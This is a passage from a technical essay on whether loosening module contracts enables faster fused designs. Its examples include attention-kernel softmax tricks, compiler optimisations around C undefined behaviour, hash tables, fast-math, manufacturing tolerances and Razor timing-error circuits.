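Wu and colleagues also estimate how many cycles freezing the maximum saves. Softmax and its corrections would take 2,304 cycles per tile on the chip's general arithmetic units, and freezing removes 512 of them, or 22 percent. Half of that saving comes from skipping corrections. The other half comes from doing the subtraction inside the matrix multiplication that produces the scores, which is possible only because the frozen shift is available before the multiplication starts, whereas the true maximum isn't known until it finishes. The second half therefore needs both a looser contract and fusion.

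The complete AMD kernels ran 2.1 to 3.2 times as fast as 16-bit attention, but most of the speedup had other causes, such as storing numbers in 4 to 8 bits.

Dense attention on the B200 has little room to get faster. In a profile of an earlier run by Stashuk and colleagues, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles. Any kernel that does the same multiplications at the same clock speed needs those 2,048 cycles, so even an ideal integral design could cut the time by only 3.6 percent.

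### Compilers that break a dependency and repair it

People derived all these kernels by hand. An ordinary compiler can't merge the loop that finds the maximum with the loop that adds up the exponentials, because the second loop needs the final result of the first. If it merged them anyway, the scores 2 and 5 would give e^(2−2) + e^(5−5) = 2 instead of e^(2−5) + e^(5−5) ≈ 1.05.

Zhao, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Neptune*, present a compiler that makes this incorrect merge on purpose and then repairs it. It looks for a function h that takes a total t computed with an old maximum m and returns the total for a new maximum m′. To find h, it solves for the score that would have produced t and puts that score into the formula with the new maximum:

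```
t = e^(x − m)   so   x = m + ln t
h(t, m, m′) = e^(m + ln t − m′) = t · e^(m − m′)
```

This is the correction that Milakov and Gimelshein used. The compiler then checks that correcting a sum gives the same result as correcting each term and adding them, which is true here because multiplication distributes over addition. If either step fails, Neptune leaves the loops separate. This happens with a variance calculation, for example, even though people have known a one-pass method for it for decades.

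The compiler in *RedFuser* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead checks whether each term splits into two factors, one that depends only on the input and one that depends only on the earlier result. For softmax, the term e^(x − m) equals e^x · e^(−m), where x is the input and m is the maximum so far. When m changes, the program divides the old total by the old value of e^(−m) and multiplies it by the new one.

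The two papers report different speedups because they chose different baselines. Neptune was on average 1.35 times as fast as the next best compiler across ten kinds of attention and several GPUs, and it produced the fastest compiled kernel in 284 of 320 cases. Its competitors included versions of FlashAttention that people had already written in Triton. On attention from the LLaMA-65B model, RedFuser was 2.8 times as fast as PyTorch's compiler and 2.6 times as fast as TVM, neither of which can fuse this chain of dependent steps by itself. It was on average only 1.09 times as fast as the handwritten FlashAttention-2.

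The RedFuser figures are therefore the better guide to what fusing around a running maximum is worth. Set beside the other steps, they look like this:

| Change | Baseline | Speed relative to baseline | Other changes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running maximum in softmax alone | Three-pass softmax | Up to 1.3 times | None |
| Attention fused around a running maximum | PyTorch's compiler; TVM | 2.8 times; 2.6 times | Different code generation and tuning |
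| Out-of-date maximum | cuDNN 9.13 | Up to 1.3 times | Scheduling, partly emulated exponentials |
| Constant shift, dense forward | FlashAttention-4 | 1.13 times | Scheduling, approximate exponentials |
| First-tile shift, causal forward | FlashAttention-4 | 0.985 times | Scheduling, skipped work |

Most of the benefit appears to come from no longer waiting for the exact maximum. Nobody has shown a large gain from the later steps alone.

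Corrections also take time. When Tang and colleagues ran both methods with equal parallelism, storing all the partial results and combining them at the end was faster than correcting them along the way. But the storing version ran out of on-chip memory beyond 112 tokens per segment, and the fastest setting needed longer segments.

### What these kernels preserve

All the kernels with ordinary exponentials would give exactly the same weights as the standard module if computers used real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. The order of additions can then change the result. In the 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Take a = 100,000,000, b = −100,000,000 and c = 1:

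```
(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1
a + (b + c) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0
```

In the second line, b + c should be −99,999,999, but the nearest number the format can hold is −100,000,000.

Changing the shift has a similar effect. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, the larger weight for the scores 2 and 5 comes out as 0.955 with no shift, 0.953 with a shift of 2, and 0.952 with a shift of 5. The true weight is 0.9526, so the standard module, which uses a shift of 5, is slightly less accurate here than a module that uses a shift of 2.

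The kernels preserve the contracts only if the contracts allow these differences. A bit-exact contract requires the same bits that the standard module returns, so it rules out a running maximum whenever the correction changes the last digit. Under this reading, the contract is over-specified, and engineers had to change it before they could use FlashAttention.

The contract could instead define the weights over the real numbers and allow a small error. All versions of FlashAttention can meet this contract if the error bound is reasonable. Contract-preserving fusion can then drop the row maximum, just as it can drop the sorted list in the median example, so nobody has to renegotiate the contract. The 2.6-fold gain over TVM is then a missed optimisation in TVM.

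This history therefore supports the claim about over-specified contracts under one reading and counts against it under the other. Zhao and colleagues adopt the real-number reading. Their proof that the repaired program is correct assumes that the order of additions doesn't matter, and they check the effect of rounding by experiment.

The real-number reading needs care when the computation itself includes rounding. RedFuser also fuses a step that scales numbers by their largest absolute value so that they fit into eight bits. The published formula corrects the scale but omits the rounding, so a kernel that rounds with a provisional scale may return slightly different numbers. As in the earlier rounding example, an error bound has to cover this difference.

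Measurements suggest that loosening the shift alone reduces accuracy only slightly. In tests by Stashuk and colleagues, the largest relative error in the causal output was 0.216 percent with the first-tile shift and 0.217 percent with FlashAttention-4. The dense kernel, which uses an approximate exponential, had an error of 0.52 percent, against 0.235 percent for FlashAttention-4. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they added their changes one at a time to 16-bit attention. Freezing the maximum and moving the row sum to the matrix units changed the output by 0.31 percent, and adding an approximate exponential raised the change to 1.8 percent.

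### Giving up the exact exponential

Approximating the exponential is a different kind of change, because it changes the weights even in exact real arithmetic. FlashAttention-4's polynomials barely change them, since the polynomials' error is tiny compared with the error from rounding the result to 16 bits. Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, replaced every exponential in FlashAttention-4 with a power of two or 1.5 times a power of two. For scores of 2 and 5, this changes e^-3 from 0.0498 to 0.0469 and lowers the smaller weight from 0.047 to 0.045.

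With 8-bit numbers and 8,192 tokens, this made the forward pass 12.4 percent faster for causal attention and 25.8 percent faster for dense attention. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.09 to 0.49 percent in five models. However, Zhu and colleagues measured perplexity with 16-bit numbers and 2,048 tokens, so the speed and quality figures come from different conditions.

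Whether this is acceptable depends on the end-to-end requirement. If users need text of about the same quality, a small rise in perplexity may be fine, and even the real-number contract is over-specified. An error bound on the weights is an imperfect substitute for that requirement. Zhu and colleagues applied two kinds of distortion to the weights, matched in average size, and found that one did more harm in most models, and the other in two.

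Their approximation also makes the row maximum matter again, because the shift affects how each exponential is rounded, so the factor e^(−m) no longer cancels exactly. In experiments on a small model with a coarser set of powers of two, measuring scores from the row maximum gave better predictions than measuring from a fixed point. As in the halving example, relaxing the contract of one module made the other module's contract stricter.

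### The case for identical bits

Bit-exact contracts make debugging easier. If a fused kernel must match the original bit for bit, any difference reveals a bug, whereas a small bug can go unnoticed if results only have to fall within an error bound. An engineer investigating a failed training run also needs to repeat it exactly. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether a change fixed the problem or the rounding happened to differ.

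Kernels can still be fused under such a contract. *Libtt* (Moritz and Dong, 2026) describes a compiler for Tenstorrent's AI chips in which several fused kernels reproduce every rounding step of the separate ones, so the results match exactly. Fusion saves trips to memory and the time needed to start each program. A small program takes 2 to 5 microseconds, and one 27-billion-parameter model runs more than 1,000 programs for each step of text generation. But the compiler can't freely remove a conversion between number formats or move work to a different arithmetic unit, because either could change the bits of the result.

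Repeating a run exactly requires less than matching the original module. The kernel only has to do its additions in the same order every time, and it can use any shift as long as it chooses the shift in the same way. FlashAttention-4's backward pass is not normally repeatable because several processors add to the same gradient in whatever order they finish. A deterministic mode fixes the order and runs at up to about 85 to 90 percent of normal speed, according to the team's blog post. Repeatable training therefore reduces the backward pass's speed by at least 10 percent, about as much as the dense kernel of Stashuk and colleagues gained.

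For some causal lengths, Stashuk and colleagues add up these gradients as integers instead. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless it overflows. The conversion adds an error of at most 0.001 for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Other parts of their backward pass still use floating-point sums, and they have not yet tested whether the whole pass is repeatable.

A few users do need the exact row maximum because they rely on a proof that assumes it. One such proof, in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), is about models in which attention must give one token a weight of exactly 1 and every other token exactly 0. The proof works for softmax if the kernel subtracts the true maximum first and its exponential returns exactly 1 at zero and exactly 0 at −256 or below. According to the paper, the proof doesn't automatically cover online and fused attention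 kernels.

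## When a looser contract gains little: undefined behaviour in C and C++

The C and C++ standards are a contract between programmers and compilers, and their writers deliberately made parts of it very loose. Researchers have since tightened some of those parts and measured how much this slows programs.

The C and C++ standards list hundreds of cases of undefined behaviour, where they set no requirement on what a program does. Examples include reading memory through a null pointer, which points to nothing, and signed overflow, where a calculation on signed integers gives a result too large for their format. As a relation, the contract pairs any input that triggers undefined behaviour with every possible output. A compiler may therefore assume that such inputs never occur, just as a circuit optimiser may ignore combinations of signals that never occur.

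C's designers wanted each basic operation to take a single instruction on every processor, and different processors once gave different results on overflow. They also wanted to avoid slow checks, such as whether a pointer still points inside its array.

GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic* gives the example of a compiler replacing (i × 2000) / 1000 with i × 2. The two expressions can give different answers, and the standard allows both. If i is 1,073,742, then i × 2000 is 2,147,484,000, just above the 32-bit signed limit of 2,147,483,647. On a processor that wraps around to negative numbers, the original expression gives −2,147,483, while the shorter one gives 2,147,484.

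### A loop that runs up to 40 percent faster

Overflow matters most in loops such as this one, which fills an array:

```
for (int i = 0; i <= n; ++i)
    a[i] = 42;
```

On a 64-bit machine, an `int` usually has 32 bits and a memory address has 64. The processor has to extend `i` to 64 bits on every pass before it can find `a[i]`, unless the compiler keeps the counter in 64 bits from the start.

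The two versions differ only if i overflows. Suppose n is 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit value. A 32-bit counter that wraps around goes from n to −2,147,483,648, so it never exceeds n and the loop never ends. A 64-bit counter goes on to 2,147,483,648 and the loop stops. If the contract required wraparound, the compiler would have to prove that n is smaller before using the 64-bit counter. Because overflow is undefined, the compiler can use it without that proof.

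*Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* (Popescu and Lopes, 2025) reports that this change makes the loop up to 40 percent faster on some processors. A programmer could get the same speed by declaring a 64-bit counter, but many C programmers use `int` out of habit.

Lopes had expected such gains to matter. When Popescu first suggested they were negligible, Lopes objected in *RE: Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C*, pointed to a loop that ran 39 percent faster, and proposed measuring each kind of undefined behaviour separately.

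### Eighteen freedoms switched off

Popescu and Lopes modified the LLVM compiler to let them switch off 18 of these freedoms, one at a time or all together. With the overflow freedom off, for example, results that overflowed had to wrap around. They compiled 24 programs with 7.3 million lines of code, including a database, a video encoder and LLVM itself. They then ran 129 performance tests on ARM, Intel and AMD processors, and treated any change of less than 2 percent as noise.

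The average effects were small. They were smaller on the Intel and AMD chips than on ARM, because the Intel and AMD chips can often run a few extra instructions alongside other work without taking longer. Switching off all 18 freedoms together hurt performance the most.

Popescu and Lopes examined 12 larger changes in detail, including these:

| Program | What the compiler could no longer assume | Change in speed | Remedy for the loss |
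|---|---|---|---|
| simdjson | Objects exist and have the usual alignment in memory | −13% | Link-time optimisation |
| espeak | Pointers into different objects never meet | −4.2% | Better pointer analysis |
| jpegxl | Pointer arithmetic stays inside an object | −4% | Better loop optimisation |
| simdjson | The programmer's own assertions are true | −4% | None |
| pbzip2 | The program never reads through a null pointer | −3.2% | Better pointer analysis |
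| sqlite | Data have the usual alignment in memory | −3% | None |
| fftw | Pointers to different types never meet | +3% | |
| jpegxl | Divisions never fail | +7% | |

In the last two rows, the program ran faster after the compiler lost a freedom, much as some circuits came out smaller when the optimiser had one freedom instead of two. The 7 percent gain was an accident, because the extra checks around divisions happened to move a busy loop to an address where it ran faster. Since moving a loop can change speed by 7 percent, a loss of 3 or 4 percent needs a close look before it is attributed to the contract.

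Popescu and Lopes judged two of the 12 changes to be unrecoverable losses. In simdjson, which parses the JSON data format, one loop checks that a string is well formed and a second loop reads it. The programmer has added statements telling the compiler that errors cannot occur in the second loop. When the compiler was no longer allowed to rely on these statements, each became a run-time check. LLVM could prove 13 of the program's 30 checks redundant but had to keep the other 17. Removing most of those would have required proving that the first loop lets only well-formed strings through, which is far beyond what compilers can do.

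The SQLite database regularly reads a four-byte flag that signals when to stop. If the compiler can determine that the flag's address is a multiple of four, it can generate a single instruction to read the flag. Otherwise it has to generate a call to a library function that may need a lock. The program reaches the flag through a chain of pointers, so the compiler can't trace the address back to where the program allocated the memory.

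### How fusion replaced the looser contract

The 13 percent loss came from a loop in simdjson that reads the same pointer from an object on every pass. Reading the pointer once, before the loop, would be faster. But if the loop runs zero times, the original program never reads the pointer, and an early read could crash if the object were invalid. In C++, calling a member function on an invalid object is undefined, so the compiler may assume that the object is valid and move the read. In separate tests, Popescu and Lopes removed the assumptions that the object is aligned and that it exists, and each change alone caused a 13 percent loss.

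Link-time optimisation recovered the loss. Compilers usually translate each source file separately, without access to callers in other files. With link-time optimisation, the compiler also optimises the program when it joins the files together. It could then establish from simdjson's callers that the object was always valid, instead of having to assume so.

This is contract-preserving fusion, since the compiler works across module boundaries without changing the contracts. For this loop, the looser contract prevented a 13 percent loss when the compiler worked file by file, but made no measurable difference when it could see the whole program. The relevant figure in the four-measurement test is the saving that remains after fusion, which is roughly zero here.

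The pattern extends beyond one program. *Performance Impact of Undefined Behavior Optimizations in C/C++* (Popescu, 2024), an earlier version of the study, covered 19 freedoms and 22 programs. It found 125 slowdowns and 42 improvements without link-time optimisation, and 43 slowdowns and 115 improvements with it.

Link-time optimisation can also speed up programs without changing the contract. *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (FP Rate)* (2026), which examines a standard set of benchmark programs, reports an 11 percent gain for a flight simulator made of many small functions and almost none for an image compressor.

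These results count against the claim that over-specified contracts are the main limit on fusion. C's contract could have been stricter in 18 ways with little loss of speed, and fusion made up for much of that loss.

### What the study left in place

The most important limit of Popescu and Lopes's study is that it left some of the compiler's freedoms in place. A C program may still do anything if it reads or writes outside an array. Defining the result would require checking many accesses, or using larger pointers that carry the array's limits. Popescu and Lopes considered the overhead too high to include this change, so the freedom they didn't test may be worth more than the ones they did.

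They also replaced some of the freedoms with rules that add little work at run time. Modern processors already wrap around on overflow, so requiring wraparound adds no instruction to an addition, while requiring the program to stop on overflow would add a check. A variable that the programmer never set could still hold an arbitrary value. Popescu and Lopes cite other measurements in which setting such variables to zero slowed the Linux kernel by 4 percent and a benchmark suite by 13 percent.

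Some of the recoveries are only predicted. Popescu and Lopes confirmed that link-time optimisation restored simdjson's speed, but the existing LLVM analysis they tried on espeak failed. They believe a moderate amount of work would fix it.

The study also covers only one compiler, released in March 2023, and single-threaded programs. Popescu and Lopes cite estimates that perfect information about undefined cases could speed up scientific software by up to 20 percent. The compiler would need more assumptions than C programmers normally supply.

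### Looser assumptions and looser guarantees

Engineers can loosen a module's contract by adding assumptions about its callers, so that the module may do anything if a caller breaks one. They can also weaken its guarantees about results, which leaves a choice of results even when every caller behaves correctly.

Undefined behaviour mostly lets compilers assume more. These assumptions concern a function's callers, so fusion can replace them by letting the compiler analyse the callers' code. If every caller passes a valid object, a good enough compiler can then determine this.

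A compiler can't infer from the code that users would accept a different result, so the fused program in the rounding example still had to round every reading. Looser guarantees about final results should therefore still be useful after fusion, and we can learn little about them from the small effects in C.

### Hash tables that may move their contents

Hash tables, which store values under keys for fast lookup, show what a looser guarantee can gain. The standard C++ table, `std::unordered_map`, guarantees pointer stability, meaning that a pointer to an element stays valid while the element is in the table, even if the table grows. In practice, the table therefore has to store each element in its own piece of memory, called a node, and follow a pointer to reach it.

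Abseil, Google's open-source C++ library, offers a "flat" table without this guarantee. It keeps the elements in one array and moves them when the array grows. Kennelly (2022), in *Performance Tip of the Week #64*, attributes the library's faster tables to these weaker guarantees. Abseil also has a "node" table that keeps pointers stable but finds elements the same way as the flat one, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of pointer stability on performance.

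Ankerl (2026) timed all three on an AMD processor, with the same hash function and roughly 32,000 to 56,000 entries. These are the times relative to the flat table:

| Table | Stable pointers | Building (integer keys) | Finding an integer key | Finding that an integer key is missing | Finding a text key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abseil flat | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abseil node | Yes | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
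| `std::unordered_map` | Yes | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Pointer stability makes building the table take 2.4 times as long, because the program has to request memory for every element. It doesn't slow searches for missing keys, which usually end before the program follows any pointer. With text keys, hashing and comparing the text take most of the time, so the tables perform about equally.

Part of the remaining gap between the node table and the standard one comes from the contract too. As Ankerl explains, the C++ standard also requires functions that expose the table's internal groups of elements and restricts when the table may reorganise itself. Together these rules force every implementation to use linked lists.

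Stable pointers can save memory when the elements are large. With 64-byte values, the node table requested 94 bytes per entry and the flat one 113, because the flat table reserves full-sized space for entries it doesn't yet have.

However, dropping pointer stability doesn't always loosen a guarantee about the program's final results. If no caller keeps a pointer while the table grows, users of the whole program can't tell which table it uses. A compiler with access to the whole program could in principle switch tables under the old contract, as with the sorted list that nobody needs, but in practice engineers choose the table.

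According to Kennelly, too much code used the standard table to change it for everyone at once. Engineers added the new tables beside it and moved callers over one by one. Abseil's documentation recommends the node table when it is hard to tell whether old code relies on stable pointers, so some programs carry the overhead of stable pointers only because nobody knows whether they need them.

### Relaxed floating-point arithmetic

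Compilers have an option, usually called `-ffast-math`, that relaxes the rules for floating-point numbers and loosens both parts of the contract. Compiler option descriptions published by SPEC (2026), the benchmark organisation, include a setting that lets the compiler assume no value is infinite or "not a number". Another SPEC page describes letting the compiler regroup operations, which can change the result, as in the attention kernels.

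The measurements in *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (FP Rate)* make it possible to compare looser rules with a better compiler. Both columns give the gain over the GCC 14 compiler with its ordinary rules:

| Program | GCC 14, relaxed rules | LLVM 22, ordinary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic simulation (fotonik3d) | 12% | About 0% |
| Image compression (astcenc) | 10% | 31% |
| Ocean simulation (roms) | 4% | 3% |
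| Weather simulation (palm) | 3% | 21% |
| Einstein's equations (cactus) | 2% | 9% |
| Colour conversion (ocio) | 0.3% | 8% |

In four of the six programs, changing the compiler helped more than relaxing the rules. Part of GCC's gain on astcenc came from better code for finding the larger of two numbers. LLVM already compiled this well under the ordinary rules, so that part of the gain reflected a missed optimisation in GCC.

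The electromagnetic simulation is the best case for the looser contract. It multiplies complex numbers by real ones, and GCC treats each real number as a complex number with an imaginary part of zero. Under the relaxed rules, GCC can drop the multiplications by zero. The ordinary rules forbid this because zero times infinity is "not a number". Even here, a programmer could write the shorter calculation by hand.

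### The checks that disappear

A looser contract can also let a compiler delete code that protects the program. Popescu and Lopes describe a well-known case in the Linux kernel, which became a registered security vulnerability in 2009. Simplified, the code was:

```
sk = tun->sk;
if (!tun)
    return POLLERR;
```

The first line reads memory through the pointer `tun`. The second checks, too late, whether `tun` is null, and the third returns an error if it is. Since reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, the compiler treated `tun` as non-null after the first line and deleted the check. The function could then continue with a null pointer instead of returning the error as the programmer intended.

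Every step of this reasoning was valid under the C standard. A mistake in the order of two lines became a security hole because the contract guaranteed nothing once the mistake had occurred. Such mistakes are common. Popescu and Lopes cite a study of more than 8,000 Debian packages in which 40 percent contained code vulnerable to this type of optimisation.

Compilers now have an option that keeps null checks. Popescu and Lopes closely examined only one case, the compression program pbzip2. The option reduced its speed by 3.2 percent, and they expect that modest improvements to LLVM would recover the loss.

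Relaxed floating-point rules can remove protection in the same way. Kahan summation adds a list of numbers while tracking the rounding error, which it subtracts at the next step. In exact arithmetic that error would always be zero, so a compiler allowed to regroup operations can delete the correction. *Verificarlo* (2015), a paper on a tool for measuring floating-point accuracy, found that compiling with `-ffast-math` deleted it. The error then grew with the length of the list instead of staying constant.

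Some failures are easier to notice. A mesh-generation program in the SPEC suite looped forever when GCC combined multiplications and additions into single instructions that round once instead of twice. The forum post *Fast math SPEC 2017 FP failure for povray* describes an image renderer that, under relaxed floating-point rules, stopped with an error that its viewing angle had to be smaller than 180 degrees.

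A program can also break the contract and still pass its tests. *Hidden benefits of undefined behavior* (2025) describes a function that multiplied a 32-bit number by a billion, which overflows for any whole number outside −2 to 2. The function worked anyway, because leaving overflow undefined let the compiler do the multiplication in 64 bits. Tests of the compiled program could not reveal the bug, but another compiler could produce a faulty program from the same code.

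## Physical products and circuits: shared parts, margins and tolerances

A compiler can delete an intermediate value because nobody outside the program sees it. Physical parts, however, have weight, take up space and give off heat, and they often do useful things that aren't specified in their contracts. An integral product may therefore be better than a modular one for reasons that have little to do with over-specified contracts.

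### One part doing two jobs

In *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, Ulrich (1995) compares two trailer designs. In the modular one, each part has a single job. The box protects the cargo from the weather, the bed carries it, and the springs suspend the trailer. Engineers can make a useful change to one part without changing its neighbours. The integral trailer has an upper and a lower shell with slots in them, and the strips of material between the slots act as springs. The shells both keep out the weather and suspend the trailer.

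Ulrich calls this function sharing. A conventional motorcycle has a steel frame separate from the engine and transmission. Some high-performance models save weight by omitting this frame, because the cast aluminium casing around the engine and transmission also holds the motorcycle together.

The casing's strength is a by-product of holding the gears. Suppose the motorcycle has to carry a load of 10 units, and a casing thick enough to hold the gears could already carry 7. If the casing's contract covers only gears and oil, the frame's designers have to plan for all 10. This waste comes from under-specifying the casing, not over-specifying it. If the contract also guaranteed that the casing could carry 7 units, and the two parts could share the load, the frame would need to carry only 3.

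Removing the frame requires a casing that can carry all 10 units. That casing would satisfy both original contracts, since it holds the gears and carries the load, unless the contracts also specify the bolts between frame and casing, which no rider asks for. As with sorting a list to find its middle value, the saving depends mostly on someone inventing the better design.

Integral products also save space by packing parts tightly, which Ulrich calls geometric nesting. Suppose two wedge-shaped parts each fit in a square box 10 cm wide. If the contracts give each part its own box, the parts take up 20 cm of width, but the wedges fit together in 10 cm. A contract could allow this saving if its boundary ran along the diagonal, but the designers would need to know both shapes first, and a later change to one wedge may force a change to the other. Ulrich's example is a car's wheel well, where a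 slight change to the wheel cover can require substantial changes to the brake disc.

Ulrich concludes that modular designs are better for qualities that depend on one part, such as the life of a tyre, because specialists can refine that part for years. Qualities that depend on nearly every part, such as weight, need an integral design. The motorcycle's designers accordingly merged the frame with the casing, where a separate frame would have added the most weight, but the ignition system could stay modular.

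### Parts that load one another

The parts of a chip mostly pass information to each other, while the parts of a gearbox pass power. Whitney (2005), in *Physical Limits to Modularity*, argues that this difference limits how modular a machine can be. By Whitney's figures, about 300 people could design a microprocessor with 3 million parts and bring it to production in three years. A car with about 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people about four years.

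A part that delivers power behaves differently depending on what it drives. Suppose an electrical source produces 5 volts with nothing connected and has an internal resistance of 10 ohms:

| Resistance of the load | Voltage at the load | Power delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ohms | 2.5 V | 0.625 W |
| 30 ohms | 3.75 V | 0.47 W |
| 10 million ohms | 5.0 V | 0.0000025 W |

With either of the first two loads, the source's output voltage depends on what is connected to it. With the third, the voltage stays at 5 volts even if the load doubles or halves, but the source delivers 250,000 times less power than to the first.

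Chip designers can accept that loss because they only need to convey a 0 or a 1. Whitney says the two resistances (strictly, impedances) on a chip differ by a factor of one million or ten million. If a turbine and a propeller had the same ratio, a turbine the size of a house would drive a propeller the size of a small fan.

A contract for the source could still guarantee a voltage of 5 − 10 × current instead of a fixed 5 volts, and the load's designers could work from that formula. Whitney's argument is more convincing for side effects such as heat, vibration and metal fatigue, because a contract can only cover interactions that its writers foresaw. These side effects can carry as much power as the machine's main function and move between parts by routes that nobody specified. A jet engine's rotor explodes unless its makers balance it to within about 0.01 percent.

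Whitney expected chips to become less modular as they used more power, and pointed to signs that this was already happening. Processors gave off so much heat that laptop makers added heat pipes and several fans, and Intel began advising its customers on cooling. Every block on such a chip could meet its logical specification while the blocks together overheated. Ready-made circuit blocks also take up more space than blocks that designers shape to fit, and from about 1990 the makers of advanced processors could no longer spare the extra space.

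### Comparing modular and integral products

Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, took apart two pairs of products. In each pair, one product had to be light and compact and the other did not. They counted how many functions there were per component, and calculated a modularity index from which components connect to which. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means a more modular product:

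| Product | Functions per component | Modularity index |
|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Mobile phone | 4.64 | 0.78 |
| Desktop computer | 4.43 | 0.87 |
| Laptop | 6.00 | 0.83 |

Both portable products were more integral, and a third measure gave the same result. In *Degree of modularity in engineering systems and products*, Hölttä-Otto and de Weck (2007) also found that products with tight limits on weight or size tend to be integral.

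These figures describe how the products are built and do not measure how much heavier a modular mobile phone would have been. The differences are also modest. An idealised, fully integral product with seven components scores 0.29, far below either portable product.

An ordinary airliner has wings for lift, a tube for passengers and a tail for control. Boeing's blended wing body merges the wing and fuselage into one shape that does some of all three jobs. Hölttä and colleagues reproduce Boeing's projection that, for about 480 passengers, it would burn 32 percent less fuel per seat than a conventional design and weigh 18 percent less at take-off. These are the manufacturer's estimates for an aircraft that existed only on paper. If they are right, the gain comes from the shape, and looser contracts for a separate wing, tube and tail would not produce it.

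### Ten parts in a row

Tolerances are a clearer case of over-specified contracts. Suppose a machine has ten parts in a row, and their total length must be within 1.0 mm of the design length. A worst-case contract allows each part an error of up to 0.1 mm. The total is then always acceptable, but it reaches the limit only if all ten parts are off by the full 0.1 mm in the same direction.

A statistical contract relies on errors partly cancelling. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √10 times that of one part. Setting each limit at three standard deviations gives

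```
allowed error of one part = 1.0 / √10 ≈ 0.32 mm
```

Each part's tolerance can now be about three times as wide, which usually makes the part cheaper. The advantage grows with the number of parts. With 100 parts, the statistical limit is ten times as wide as the worst-case limit.

But the new contract isn't strictly sound, because ten parts that are each 0.32 mm too long add up to an error of 3.2 mm. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the design length, about one assembly in 370 falls outside the limit. Whether this counts as renegotiation depends on the end-to-end requirement. If users accept that failure rate, or the factory can measure every finished assembly and scrap the bad ones, the worst-case contract was over-specified. If every assembly has to fit and nobody can check it afterwards, the statistical contract violates the requirement.

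It also breaks down when its assumptions fail:

| Errors of the parts | Parts outside ±0.32 mm | Assemblies outside ±1.0 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, centred and bell-shaped | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Independent, but spread evenly over the whole range | 0% | 8% |
| The same in all ten parts, because one mould made them | 0.3% | 34% |
| Independent, but 0.1 mm too long on average | 2% | 50% |

In the last row, a worn tool makes every part slightly long. An inspector who measures each part separately would reject only 2 percent of them, but more than 40 percent of the assemblies built from the rest would be too long.

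Under the worst-case contract, an inspector can measure one part and say whether it complies. A statistical contract covers the process that produces the parts. To check whether that process is centred and its errors are independent, the inspector must measure many parts and know something about how the factory made them.

Engineers can avoid the statistics by cutting the tenth part to fit. The total is then right even if the other nine are quite inaccurate. But the tenth part's contract now depends on measurements of the other nine, so nobody can make that part in advance.

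### How digital circuits stop errors from adding up

Digital circuits avoid this accumulation of errors. In Whitney's example, a chip reads anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a 0 and anything from 4.5 to 5 volts as a 1. Suppose each logic gate's output is within 0.2 volts of the ideal, and interference shifts it by at most 0.3 volts on the way to the next gate. The next gate still reads the signal correctly and sends out a new one within 0.2 volts of the ideal, so the error can be no larger after ten gates than after one.

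The second part of the digital contract is timing. A gate's output is briefly wrong while its inputs are changing, so most chips have a clock, and the output of each block of logic must settle before the next tick. Designers can then ignore what happens between ticks.

This timing contract wastes energy because it has to hold in the worst case. Gates are slower at a lower voltage, and their speed also varies with temperature, small manufacturing differences and the data they are processing. As Das, Roberts and colleagues (2006) explain in *A Self-Tuning DVS Processor Using Delay-Error Detection and Correction*, designers normally keep the voltage high enough for the worst combination of these conditions. The chip therefore uses extra energy all the time, even though that combination rarely occurs.

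In 2003, engineers at the University of Michigan and ARM introduced Razor, a design with a looser timing contract. It lowers the voltage until some answers arrive late, then corrects them. Flip-flops, the small circuits that record each block's answer at the tick, get a backup that records the answer again half a cycle later. If the two differ, the processor uses the backup's value and discards any work that relied on the wrong one. A block of logic can therefore occasionally settle after the tick, as long as it always settles within another half cycle.

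The Razor team measured how often a multiplier made errors as they lowered its voltage. At 1.52 volts it made about one error in 1.8 billion multiplications. At 1.36 volts it was wrong 1.3 percent of the time. The energy per operation is proportional to the square of the voltage, so running at 1.36 volts saves the following, before the energy for corrections:

| Compared with | Voltage | Energy saved |
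|---|---|---|
| Lowest voltage with no errors at 27 °C | 1.54 | 22% |
| The same, with a 10 percent margin for time | 1.63 | 30% |
| The same, with the margin and at 85 °C | 1.69 | 35% |

The first row shows the saving from letting rare calculations run late. The remaining savings come from removing margins for conditions that were absent during the test.

The team also simulated an adder running 11 standard programs, this time including the energy for corrections. Razor reduced the adder's energy by 24 to 64 percent, 42 percent on average, and slowed the programs by at most 2.5 percent. These figures assume that the adder has its own adjustable voltage, so a whole processor would save as much only if its other parts could run at equally low voltages. Das and colleagues later built a 64-bit processor with Razor. *A Power-Efficient 32 bit ARM Processor Using Timing-Error Detection and Correction*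 (Bull, Das and colleagues, 2011) applies Razor to an ARM design and notes that a manufacturer can use the reclaimed margin either to lower each chip's power or to let more chips in a batch pass.

The looser time limit means that a block must also not be too fast. If its next answer arrives within half a cycle, the backup records that one by mistake. To prevent this, the first Razor processor needed 2,498 small delay circuits, which used about 3 percent of its power. A late signal can also leave a flip-flop at a voltage between those for 0 and 1, which breaks the other half of the digital contract. Razor includes a detector for this, but a very small chance of failure remains.

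### A circuit that ignored the digital contract

Wider tolerances and Razor both keep the modules, so people can still build a part or a logic block from its own contract. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit with no such contracts inside it.

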